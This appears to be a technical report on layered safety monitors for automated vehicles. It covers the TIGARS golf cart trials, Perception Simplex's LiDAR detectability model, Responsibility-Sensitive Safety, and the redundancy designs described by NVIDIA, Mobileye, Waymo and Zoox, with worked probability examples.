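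Even with a very powerful computer, the system could process only about 57 seconds of data in a minute, and the delay accumulated. The time for each processing cycle also varied from test to test, so the researchers could not repeat a test exactly. They tried to align the time stamps of the LiDAR and the object detection with the slowest input, but the overall lag remained. They concluded that solving the problem would have required a simulator with strict real-time timing, which was impractical with off-the-shelf software.

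Timing matters particularly when two channels check each other. If the cart approaches a parked car at 5 metres per second and the stereo result is 0.3 seconds older than the LiDAR result, the two distances will differ by 1.5 metres even if both sensors measure perfectly. With a tolerance of 1 metre, the adjudicator would report a disagreement. The same cart on rollers would show no disagreement, because its distance to the panel does not change. Engineers can correct for a constant delay by comparing measurements with matching time stamps, but a delay that varies from run to run is harder to correct.

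Unrepeatable tests also make it harder to assess an update. If the cart brakes correctly before a change and late after it, the change may be responsible, or the simulator may have run differently. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that engineers would have to examine such results closely. A retrained network would be even harder to assess, because it can miss some objects it previously detected while improving on average, as the project's traffic data showed. Engineers could repeat each test many times and compare the failure rates, but this would take much more computing time.

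The table compares what the researchers reported from each setting.

| Problem | On the rollers | In ViViD |
|---|---|---|
| Low detection rate for vehicles | Yes | No |
| Full stop after one brake command | Yes | No |
| LiDAR misses obstacles in the camera's blind spot | Yes | No |
| Scattered stereo distances | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulating lag and unrepeatable runs | Not reported | Yes |

The problems in the first three rows appeared only on real hardware. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute them to the developers' mistaken assumptions about the off-the-shelf equipment and its surroundings, not to the control algorithm, which was the focus of the simulation. A simulator contains the same assumptions, so if the developers don't know that the cart must stop after a brake command, they will not program the virtual cart to do so.

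Some of these problems are stronger evidence against the vehicle than others. The braking behaviour came from the cart itself and would have occurred anywhere. The low detection rate was at least partly due to the printed panel. The LiDAR's blind spot is intermediate evidence, because the researchers had placed the obstacle in a cramped room, but the monitor was supposed to cover close objects. The stereo distances were scattered in both settings, so the test room cannot fully explain the scatter, and a fault in the calculation is more likely.

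Even with hardware tests, the researchers thought that a good simulator could in some cases be better than an expensive copy of the real environment, and it can simulate accidents without endangering anyone. University of York guidance on simulation uses the TEV as an example and repeats the project's finding that off-the-shelf tools, including ViViD, did not perform as expected. Bloomfield and colleagues add that many of the faults had nothing to do with machine learning but reduced confidence in the test equipment. This made even expected test results difficult to trust.

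The published results do not include the number of test runs, the detection rates or the number of joint failures. They show several ways one channel can depend on another, but they cannot show how much safer the LiDAR made the cart.

### Braking only after several signals

The researchers proposed that the cart brake only after several consecutive brake signals, so that a single bad reading would not trigger the brakes. They did not say how many signals to require or report testing the idea. The effect of this rule depends on how often false signals occur and whether they tend to occur in a row.

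Suppose each image has a probability p of producing a false brake signal, independently of the others. The mean number of images until n false signals occur in a row is

(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)·pⁿ)

If 1% of images produce a false brake signal (p = 1%) and the cart processes ten images a second, braking on a single signal causes a needless stop about every 10 seconds. Requiring three signals in a row raises the interval to about 1.01 million images, or 28 hours. If every image of a real obstacle produces a brake signal, this requirement delays braking by two images, or 0.2 seconds, in which a cart moving at 5 metres per second travels one metre.

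The added delay is longer if the detector misses the obstacle in some images, because each miss restarts the count. The table compares several rules, assuming that misses are also independent from image to image. It gives the time to brake from the moment the obstacle appears, counting each image as a tenth of a second.

| Brake signals required | Mean time between needless stops | Mean time to brake, obstacle detected in 90% of images | Mean time to brake, obstacle detected in 50% of images |
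|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 seconds | 0.11 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| Two in a row | 17 minutes | 0.23 seconds | 0.60 seconds |
| Three in a row | 28 hours | 0.37 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Five in a row | 32 years | 0.69 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Any three of the last five | 4.8 hours | 0.33 seconds | 0.73 seconds |

If a detector finds an obstacle in only half the images, requiring three signals in a row adds 1.2 seconds on average. A cart at 5 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time, which is more than its braking distance. The repair could therefore make the cart more dangerous if its detection rate were anywhere near as low as it was with the printed car. Accepting any three signals out of the last five halves the time the weak detector takes to trigger braking, and needless stops remain fairly rare.

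These long intervals between needless stops depend on the false signals being independent, but a shadow or a bad stereo match can last for several images. Suppose false signals occur in 1% of images, but each is followed by another with probability one half. They then come in bursts that begin every 20 seconds on average. A quarter of the bursts last at least three images, so the cart would stop needlessly about every 80 seconds. Requiring three signals in a row would make needless stops 4 times rarer, instead of about 10,000 times rarer. Even if only one false signal in ten were followed by another, the interval would be under 19 minutes, compared with 28 hours for independent signals.

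The TEV's stereo readings seem to have contained both brief and lasting errors. The readings varied between successive images of a stationary object, and a rule requiring several signals could filter out much of that variation. But the variation also depended on how close the objects were and how many the system had detected, and these conditions can last for many images.

The designer could also reduce the harm from false signals by letting the cart release its brakes when a signal ends. A cart that brakes at 2.5 m/s² would then lose only 0.25 metres per second during a false signal that lasts a tenth of a second. The TEV lost all its speed because it could not release its brakes. Letting it do so would not delay its response to a real obstacle, but it would remove a useful protection, because a cart that must stop completely will not speed up again when its detector briefly fails to detect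 a pedestrian.

The two channels need not use the same number of signals. A designer could require three from the stereo camera, whose readings were noisy, but let one LiDAR signal stop the cart if tests showed that the LiDAR rarely raised false alarms. The monitor was already braking too late, for a reason the researchers had not found, and requiring three LiDAR signals as well would delay it by at least another fifth of a second.

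## Rule-based monitors with proven limits: formal analysis and simulation

TIGARS found the gaps in its golf cart's LiDAR monitor through trials. Engineers can instead choose a rule simple enough to let them calculate which obstacles the monitor will detect, and then keep the vehicle slow enough to stop for them. The most fully developed example is Perception Simplex, in which Bansal and colleagues used a LiDAR monitor to check the Apollo driving software.

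### The Simplex idea

A Simplex architecture combines a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simple controller that they can, and a rule for choosing which one is in control. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed it in the 1990s. In 1998, Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it as a way to upgrade control software on a running system, with trusted software ready to take over if the new version malfunctioned.

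The rule must act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the simple controller can only brake and needs 30 metres to stop. If a wall is 50 metres ahead, the capable controller can stay in charge, as it may be about to turn. The simple controller must take over by 30 metres, because at 29 it is too late to stop. To prove the design safe, engineers must show that the vehicle starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe, and that control always switches before the vehicle leaves the set of such states.

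*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a complement to pre-deployment testing and verification, which cannot cover every situation a vehicle will meet. In its scheme, testing supplies the monitor's thresholds and verification supplies the properties that the monitor enforces.

### What a monitor can watch

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor watches for conditions in which the learned component performs badly, such as heavy rain. A health monitor watches the component's internal state for signs of stress, such as unusual activity inside the network or a sudden rise in its use of computing power. A behaviour monitor checks the component's inputs and outputs against fixed limits, for example by testing whether the target speed is too high for the distance to the nearest obstacle.

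Environment and health monitors give only indirect evidence of a missed detection, since a network can miss a pedestrian in clear weather with no sign of malfunction. A behaviour monitor can detect the error, but only if it has its own information about the pedestrian.

Once a monitor detects a problem, the vehicle can rely on other sensors, drive more slowly or move to a safe place. If every sensor fails, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an "eyes closed" strategy, in which the vehicle slows to a stop while staying clear of anywhere other vehicles could be.

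Their feasibility test for a monitor requires a region of operation that is safe, useful and easier to assure than the learned component. The monitor must also detect that the vehicle is leaving this region in time for the recovery to work. Limiting the vehicle to walking pace would be safe and easy to check, but would make it useless on most roads. Requiring it to drive as a careful person would is useful, but no easier to check than the network. Perception Simplex uses a rule between these extremes, a speed limit that depends on how far away the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle.

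### Why the monitor does not need to recognise objects

Bansal and colleagues first reduce the detection task to what collision avoidance requires. They describe driving as reaching a destination without entering any area that an obstacle occupies. Avoiding every such area is the same as avoiding their union, so the vehicle needs to know which ground is occupied but not what occupies it.

An obstacle's height matters only if the vehicle might pass underneath. Underestimating an obstacle's distance causes needless braking, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the monitor needs a strict limit on overestimates. It can ignore an obstacle completely hidden behind another, as long as it detects the one in front. Each obstacle is then reduced to a distance and a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross.

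The argument is convincing for stationary objects, but the researchers acknowledge that knowing a moving object's class helps to predict where it will go. Without the class, the monitor has to allow for every movement the object could make, which may lead to more braking.

### Calculating what the LiDAR will detect

The monitor finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, an algorithm by Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss. It takes about 40 milliseconds to process a cloud of 169,600 points on a single core of a small embedded computer.

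The algorithm applies the slope test described earlier, starting from the lowest point in each column, which it assumes is on the ground. The slope between two neighbouring points is the angle

α = arctan(difference in height / horizontal distance)

On flat ground, α is zero. If α changes by more than a threshold, the algorithm treats the point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues set this threshold at 10 degrees.

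Suppose, with invented dimensions, that a LiDAR is 2 metres above the road and a vertical obstacle stands 30 metres away. One beam reaches the road at 28 metres. The next would reach it at 33 metres, so it hits the obstacle 18 centimetres above the ground. The angle α between these two points is 5.2 degrees, which is small enough that the algorithm treats the higher one as ground. The next beam up is 50 centimetres above the ground at 30 metres. If the obstacle is at least that tall, the beam hits it directly above the previous point, α rises to 90 degrees and the algorithm detects the obstacle. If the obstacle is 30 centimetres tall, the beam passes over it and the algorithm misses it.

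Two beams on a vertical surface are always enough, because the angle rises from zero to 90 degrees in two steps and at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. One beam is enough only if it hits the obstacle high enough above the last ground point, or close enough behind that point, for the angle to exceed the threshold.

Because the beams are separate, the smallest detectable height rises and falls as the distance changes. The researchers therefore draw a straight line above all these values and use it as a conservative limit:

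y ≥ ax + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the LiDAR and the threshold. The algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle that satisfies this condition. They call this the detectability model and extend it to sloping surfaces, sloping ground, measurement noise and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as the body of a car. With the LiDAR settings from the Waymo data, the smallest detectable height stayed below half a metre at distances up to 75 metres in the cases they plotted, before they added the margin of the straight line.

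If a regulator required vehicles to detect everything at least half a metre tall, and a monitor had a = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, detection would be certain up to (0.5 − 0.2)/0.01 = 30 metres.

### From detection distance to speed limit

The monitor compares its own obstacles with Apollo's list of objects whenever either changes:

1. It takes an obstacle that Depth Clustering has found and checks whether Apollo's detections cover it. If they do, the monitor moves on to the next obstacle.
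2. If they don't, it calculates where the obstacle could be, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration, during the time the vehicle would need to stop.
3. If that area overlaps the vehicle's planned path at the same moment, the monitor applies the brakes.

The guarantee, which Bansal and colleagues state as Theorem 4, also requires a speed limit. The stopping-distance formula gives this limit as √((at)² + 2aD) − at, where a is now the braking deceleration and D is the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. If the model's conditions hold, a vehicle travelling below this speed will not hit any stationary obstacle of the required height that Apollo misses.

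If the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle at 30 metres, and the vehicle starts braking 0.5 seconds later at 6 m/s², the speed limit without the margin is √(9 + 360) − 3, or about 16 metres per second (58 km/h). The vehicle covers 8 metres before it brakes and 22 while braking. At 72 km/h, the monitor would reduce the force of the crash but not prevent it, because the vehicle would still be moving at about 46 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

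The guarantee covers only obstacles that Apollo fails to detect. If Apollo detects a deer but does not brake for it, the monitor does nothing, and if Apollo detects the deer after the monitor has started braking, the monitor releases the brakes. The researchers defend this by arguing that the monitor cannot determine whether hitting the deer might avoid a worse collision. As a result, the monitor provides no protection if Apollo detects a person and wrongly predicts that they will move away.

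The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from ground. The working monitor groups points into objects and filters out noise as well, and it would miss a distant obstacle if the filter discarded the few points on it.

### Tests on recorded and simulated driving

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from the 202 in Waymo's validation data. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. The model excludes about 5,200 of these because they were closer than the point where the lowest beam reaches the ground. Of the rest, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An obstacle counted as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of its width as seen from the vehicle and overestimated its distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5%.

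By this measure the algorithm detected 7,402 and apparently missed 163. The researchers inspected the 163 by eye. In 153 cases they judged that the label was larger than the real obstacle or out of place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. They concluded that the algorithm had not missed any obstacles.

The result supports the model, but it is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate successes would be, because the labels count the same obstacle again in successive scans, as the ten from one vehicle show, and all come from only 16 scenes. The researchers also decided for themselves which apparent misses to excuse. They did not count false detections, so the test cannot show how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily.

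In the LGSVL driving simulator, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the path of a car driven by Apollo. They varied the initial speed from 5 to 40 metres per second and the initial distance from 10 to 100 metres, and repeated each combination ten times in three configurations, for 2,400 runs in total. In the first configuration, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which is the best possible response. In the third, they deleted the obstacle from Apollo's detections and left the monitor to respond.

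For the simulated LiDAR and an obstacle 75 centimetres tall, the speed limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). The monitored car had the same outcomes as the car that braked immediately when driving below this limit, but more collisions above it. The limit corresponds to guaranteed detection at about 21 metres. The LiDAR's range was 100 metres, so in this case the gaps between the beams restricted the speed much more than the range did.

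The calculation of that limit assumed a computing delay of 0.01 seconds. Excluding time spent waiting for new data, the researchers measured a worst case of about 0.038 seconds for the monitor's obstacle detection and 0.010 seconds for comparing the results and deciding whether to brake. Including both delays lowers the limit only to 17.4 metres per second. Waiting another tenth of a second for the next LiDAR scan would lower it to 16.7.

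False detections occurred in the simulator, but the researchers give no rate. Brief ones had little effect on the car's speed when it passed an obstacle in the next lane, and at high speeds they sometimes prevented a collision because the car had already started to brake.

Popov and Strigini's warning about fault injection also applies, since the researchers deleted an obstacle that was easy for the LiDAR to detect.

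### A monitor for following other vehicles

Perception Simplex gives no guarantee for an obstacle moving towards the vehicle or crossing its path. Another rule-based monitor, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), deals with moving traffic. Bloomfield and colleagues mention it as an example of a more sophisticated monitor. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its minimum distance behind another vehicle in the same lane is

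d = v₁ρ + ½gρ² + (v₁ + gρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

where v₁ is the speed of the following vehicle and v₂ that of the vehicle in front. The following vehicle takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to g. It then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle in front may brake at up to B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. If the vehicle in front is stationary and the following vehicle does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance.

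If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, g = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 22 metres. The formula can also serve as a speed monitor. If the vehicle in front slows to 15 metres per second while the gap is still 22 metres, solving for v₁ gives a new limit of about 17 metres per second for the follower.

The RSS calculation depends on accurate measurements. If the follower is moving at 20 metres per second and the perception system reports the same speed for a vehicle in front that is moving at 15, RSS requires a gap of only 22 metres when 33 are needed. If the perception system misses the vehicle, RSS sets no limit. When the planner and the RSS monitor use the same list of objects, neither will respond to a vehicle missing from it. RSS therefore protects against bad driving decisions but not against perception errors, some of which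 Perception Simplex is designed to handle.

### When the assumptions fail

Bansal and colleagues state that Perception Simplex's guarantee holds only if laser pulses return from the first solid surface they hit, data arrives complete and on time, and the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration. The table shows what happens in the earlier example when one of these conditions fails.

| Condition | Highest safe speed | Speed at impact if the vehicle was travelling at 58 km/h |
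|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 58 km/h | No impact |
| Data arrive half a second late | 50 km/h | 36 km/h |
| Braking at 3 m/s² on a slippery road | 43 km/h | 41 km/h |
| Certain detection only at 15 metres | 39 km/h | 48 km/h |
| Haze cuts a 75-metre LiDAR range to 7.5 metres | 25 km/h | 58 km/h |
| Dense fog cuts it to 0.75 metres | 4 km/h | 58 km/h |

The last two rows use the researchers' rule of thumb that haze reduces a LiDAR's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. They describe this as a limitation and leave the accurate calculation to others. The vehicle must also detect the fog and estimate its own range before it can apply the lower limit. If it overestimates that range, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the monitor's logic is correct.

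Delays are a realistic concern as well, as the golf cart's unexplained late stop showed.

Occlusion is a separate problem because ignoring an object hidden behind a parked van is safe only while the object stays there. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 58 km/h, the vehicle covers 8 of those metres before it starts to brake. The model also excludes some obstacles even in clear weather, including objects below the required height, surfaces that absorb or transmit the laser pulses, and surfaces that slope up from the road at less than 10 degrees. The beams can also miss a very thin object.

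The safety the monitor adds therefore depends on where the learned detector's misses occur. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 10,000 obstacles, and the monitor's conditions fail in 5% of encounters. Suppose also that the monitor catches every obstacle when its conditions hold and none when they fail. About 5 obstacles remain undetected if the detector's misses are unrelated to those conditions, but 40 remain if 40 of the misses occur when the conditions fail. The proof establishes how the monitor behaves under its stated conditions, but engineers still have to measure how often the detector fails outside them.

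### Later Simplex designs

The work has appeared under several titles. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) first presented the detectability model. "Synergistic Redundancy", a 2022 title in the bibliography of *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), appears to be an earlier name for Perception Simplex. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends the approach to air taxis, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) covers autonomous systems based on deep learning more generally.

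The most direct successor, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), addresses needless braking by letting the monitor use one output of the learned software, the position of the lane markings. When the learned software misses an obstacle, the monitor brakes if the obstacle is in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane, and ignores it if it is farther to the side.

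They tested this in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that uses a camera and a LiDAR. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Runs completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
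| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex completed only one run past an obstacle in the next lane, which is the clearest evidence that its caution makes it less practical. If a vehicle usually stops for a parked car in the next lane when its learned detector has missed that car, it fails the "useful" part of the feasibility test on many streets. Lane information helped considerably, but the monitor still stopped the vehicle in 3 of the 10 runs. These figures come from one obstacle layout in daylight and clear weather, without traffic, so they are not rates for ordinary driving.

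Using a learned output in the monitor creates a new way for one fault to defeat both the monitor and the obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the monitor use a learned function only if that function neither feeds the detector nor depends on it. This rules out an image-processing step that feeds the detector, since a fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and also mislead the monitor. It also rules out functions that depend on the detector, because they would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

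Under these conditions, they prove that the original guarantee still holds when obstacle detection fails and lane detection is correct. If both fail, the protection is weaker. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes an unsafe driving decision, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of an unsafe decision is then

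- without a monitor: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- with Perception Simplex: f₁
- with lane information in the monitor: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

The researchers call the extra risk marginal, but the formulas do not guarantee that. If f₁ is 0.2 and the other two are 0.9, the results are 0.92, 0.20 and 0.85, so the monitor loses most of its value when both functions fail. An obstacle in the vehicle's own lane could then appear to be in the next lane, and the monitor would only release the throttle.

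How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. The proof treats them as independent because neither uses the other's output, but that does not make their failures statistically independent. In TransFuser++, one model produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR, so low sun or an unfamiliar road could affect both. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to these functions as it does to two detectors. The experiments assumed correct lane detection and did not measure the correlation between failures.

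*Synergistic Simplex* also sends information from the monitor to the planner. When the monitor finds a missed obstacle, it can send the planner the obstacle's position and request a new path before braking. It then checks the new path and brakes only if that path is still unsafe. In a separate test in nuPlan, another driving simulator, the vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs, usually because the planner had changed lanes early enough. TransFuser++ cannot accept such instructions, so the researchers did not test communication in both directions in one vehicle.

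## What makers disclose about layered designs on public roads

Companies that build automated cars for public roads also combine separate channels and monitors, but in their product pages, talks and safety reports they disclose much more about what each layer is for than about how often it fails. Outsiders know these designs mainly from the companies' own accounts.

### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

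The chip maker NVIDIA chose the new Mercedes-Benz CLA to debut its driving software, DRIVE AV. DRIVE AV is a level 2 system, so the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. NVIDIA describes two software "stacks" that run in parallel. An end-to-end model does the core driving, and a classical safety stack adds redundancy and guardrails.

Accounts differ on how the car chooses between its end-to-end model and a simpler stack. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler stack when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), NVIDIA vice president Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the end-to-end model's. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025)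 shows "safety guardrails" and two possible outputs, a "Validated E2E Plan" and a "Fallback Plan".

These may all describe the same mechanism, but the details determine which mistakes it can correct. An evaluator that switches only when confidence is low has the same weakness as the TIGARS cascade, because it cannot correct a confident mistake. An evaluator that compares paths needs its own information about the road. If it relies on the classical stack's list of objects, it can account for a pedestrian whom only the classical stack has detected. But if only the end-to-end model has responded to the pedestrian, the model's braking will look needless, and the evaluator might choose the classical stack's more comfortable path straight ahead. Choosing whichever path is more cautious would avoid this but cause more needless braking.

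The benefit of the second stack also depends on what it shares with the first. RoboHorizon reports that the car has no LiDAR and that both stacks run on a single Orin chip, so a failure of that chip could disable both. In a level 2 car, the driver is then the remaining fallback. NVIDIA claims redundancy "across AV sensing, planning and execution", but does not explain which sensors supply which stack.

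Suppose the end-to-end model misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, including 30 the cameras could not see because of glare or dirt. The table shows how many of those 100 the safety stack would also miss under three hypothetical designs.

| Safety stack | What it misses among the 100 | Both stacks miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same cameras, different method | All 30 hidden people and a tenth of the other 70 | 37 |
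| Same cameras, networks trained on the same recordings | All 30 hidden people and half of the other 70 | 65 |
| Same cameras, different method, plus a radar that detects 20 of the hidden people | 10 hidden people and a tenth of the other 70 | 17 |

The "classical" stack in the second row may still contain learned components. NVIDIA's general safety report describes perception software that combines traditional signal processing with more than 20 neural networks, but does not identify it as the CLA's safety stack. For its newer Halos operating system, also intended for robotaxis, NVIDIA describes guardrails made of "deterministic, rule-based functions", including perception. A trained network can also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input.

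A car without LiDAR must find pedestrians largely from images, and engineers have no complete written rule for doing that. The safety stack therefore most likely follows written rules when it plans a path but uses some learned perception to detect obstacles. It would still differ usefully from the end-to-end model, because engineers can inspect its list of objects and its planning rules.

The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that NVIDIA meant its large Alpamayo model to act as a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually running in cars. Each new version of the end-to-end stack could change which pedestrians both it and the safety stack miss, even if the safety stack stayed the same.

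The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. The rating is independent evidence about the whole car, covering both crash protection and crash avoidance. It does not measure how often the two stacks disagree or how often the car then chooses the right one.

### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, separates its channels by sensor. Its *True Redundancy* distinguishes complementary sensors from redundant ones. Complementary sensors each contribute part of a single model of the surroundings, such as lane markings from a camera and distances from a LiDAR. In Mobileye's redundant design, a camera channel and a radar-LiDAR channel must each detect everything the car needs and build a full model.

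*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly argues that overlapping fields of view provide redundancy without independence, and proposes combining two sensing subsystems that can each operate the vehicle without the other.

Mobileye ran one fleet of test cars on cameras alone and another on radar and LiDAR alone to develop the channels separately. This is stronger evidence of separation than a diagram showing two channels, because neither fleet could drive if its channel depended on the other's sensors. Mobileye also uses different methods within the camera channel, which detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in one image and by triangulating their position from several cameras. Both methods rely on the cameras, so they protect better against recognition errors than against glare.

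The channels have other things in common. Both world models pass through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so a wrong assumption about how hard other vehicles can brake would affect both. Heavy fog can weaken both cameras and LiDAR, although it affects radar less. The same company also decides what each channel must detect, so it could omit the same unusual object from both sets of requirements.

Mobileye uses technology from its camera channel in SuperVision, a driver-assistance system, so customers' cars provide evidence mainly about that channel. Driving with SuperVision can reveal what the cameras miss, but measuring how often a radar-LiDAR channel would miss the same things requires a car that carries both channels.

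### The Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

Mobileye uses a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) when channels disagree. Mobileye illustrates it with a camera as the primary, a radar as the guardian and a LiDAR as the fallback. The car follows the camera and radar if they agree on whether to brake, and follows the LiDAR if they don't.

| Camera (primary) | Radar (guardian) | LiDAR (fallback) | The car |
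|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Brake | Either answer | Brakes |
| Brake | Don't brake | Brake | Brakes |
| Brake | Don't brake | Don't brake | Doesn't brake |
| Don't brake | Brake | Brake | Brakes |
| Don't brake | Brake | Don't brake | Doesn't brake |
| Don't brake | Don't brake | Either answer | Doesn't brake |

For a decision with two options, this is the same as a two-out-of-three vote, so no single sensor can make the car brake. If the LiDAR detects a person in dark clothing but the camera and radar do not, the car drives on.

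Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025) contrasts PGF with braking whenever any sensor requests it. To compare them, suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of missing a danger and the same chance of a false alarm, with all errors independent.

| Rule | Mean time between needless braking | Mean time between missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
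| Brake if any of three requests it | 333 hours | 1 billion hours |
| PGF | 333,000 hours | 333,000 hours |

PGF gives up much theoretical protection against misses to prevent needless braking. The figures in its favour also assume that the sensors' misses are independent. If misses had a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of sensors, PGF would miss a danger once every 30,000 to 91,000 hours, depending on how often all three sensors missed together.

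Voting doesn't work for a decision such as where the lane runs, because three systems can give three different answers. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, therefore assign the systems different jobs. The primary and the fallback each predict the lane, while the guardian only checks whether the primary's prediction is valid. The car uses the primary's prediction if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise uses the fallback's, which nothing in this rule checks.

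The rule goes wrong in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two failures. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz prove that if each system fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the combined error is of order ε². With ε at 1%, the rule gives a wrong lane about 3 times in 10,000. But if worn road markings mislead both the primary and the guardian, so that the guardian accepts half of the primary's errors, the car follows a wrong lane about 51 times in 10,000, which is about half the error rate of the primary alone.

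The guardian's independence from the primary therefore matters most. A false alarm by the guardian does less harm than one by a monitor that can only brake, because the car usually has a good alternative path to follow.

The PGF example also uses three channels, while True Redundancy combines radar and LiDAR in one channel. An older Mobileye fact sheet proposed three levels of redundancy in front of a consumer car and two elsewhere, with a single LiDAR facing forwards. If a camera and a radar at the sides disagreed, there would be no third sensor to resolve the conflict. A second method applied to the same camera images could resolve it, but might share the camera's error.

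### Mobileye's case for less test driving

Mobileye also presents separate channels as a way to reduce testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the 2017 paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calculates that direct validation would mean recording the driving of 3.3 million cars for a year. It proposes three subsystems built on different technologies and a majority vote. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error with probability at most p, the probability of a dangerous error by the majority is at most

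3cp²

where c allows for correlation between the errors of any two subsystems. It is 1 if those errors are independent, and 10 if joint errors are up to ten times as frequent as independence would predict.

Mobileye claims that, with two channels, each needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a system that fuses its sensors before building a model needs hundreds of millions. For a target of one failure in 100 million hours, each channel would need about 30,000 hours of failure-free data, and a fused system would need about 300 million. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated the same saving in numbers of images rather than hours. In both cases, the saving requires the channels to be independent.

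With a correlation of 0.01, however, the pair would fail about once in 990,000 hours, a hundred times more often than the target, and the factor c would be 101. If each channel failed once per 1,000 hours, the same correlation would make c only 11. A value of c that engineers measure on early, unreliable detectors may therefore be far too low for better ones.

As with the pair of pedestrian detectors, demonstrating near-independence would require enough test driving to cancel the saving. It takes about 30,000 camera failures in which the other channel works, which means 300 million hours of driving at one camera failure per 10,000 hours. Engineers could collect failures faster by driving in bad weather and other difficult conditions, but they would then need to know how common those conditions are in ordinary driving.

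The paper asserts that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. A low correlation is plausible because the sensors rely on different physics, but the calculation requires a correlation close to zero in everyday traffic, and Mobileye does not appear to have published a measurement of that correlation.

Mobileye's founder, Amnon Shashua, gives a second reason for separate channels, which is that the vehicle can continue safely on one if the other fails. This reason is easier to accept than the first, at least for failures such as a dead camera, because the car can detect them and doesn't need a vote to determine which channel to use.

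### Checking layers at Waymo and Zoox

Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, radar and LiDAR, and a separate onboard validation layer monitors the driving software. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) says this layer checks every path the software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

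The layer is AI-based, unlike the monitor in Perception Simplex. It can therefore judge more complicated situations than a short written rule can, but engineers have less reason to believe it might be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby's simple bound requires that possibility.

Waymo's checker may rely on the same information as the component that plans the car's path. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of its large driving model combines data from all three kinds of sensor. Another part uses the result to generate both the car's path and "signals for trajectory validation". If the first part misses a pedestrian and the checker has no other source, a path through that pedestrian will pass the collision check. Waymo does not explain how much the checker can perceive independently.

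Zoox, another robotaxi company, is more explicit. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which carries Zoox's own text, describes an extra collision-checking layer with "its own perception and algorithms". This layer checks whether the main system's path is safe and can intervene if it is not.

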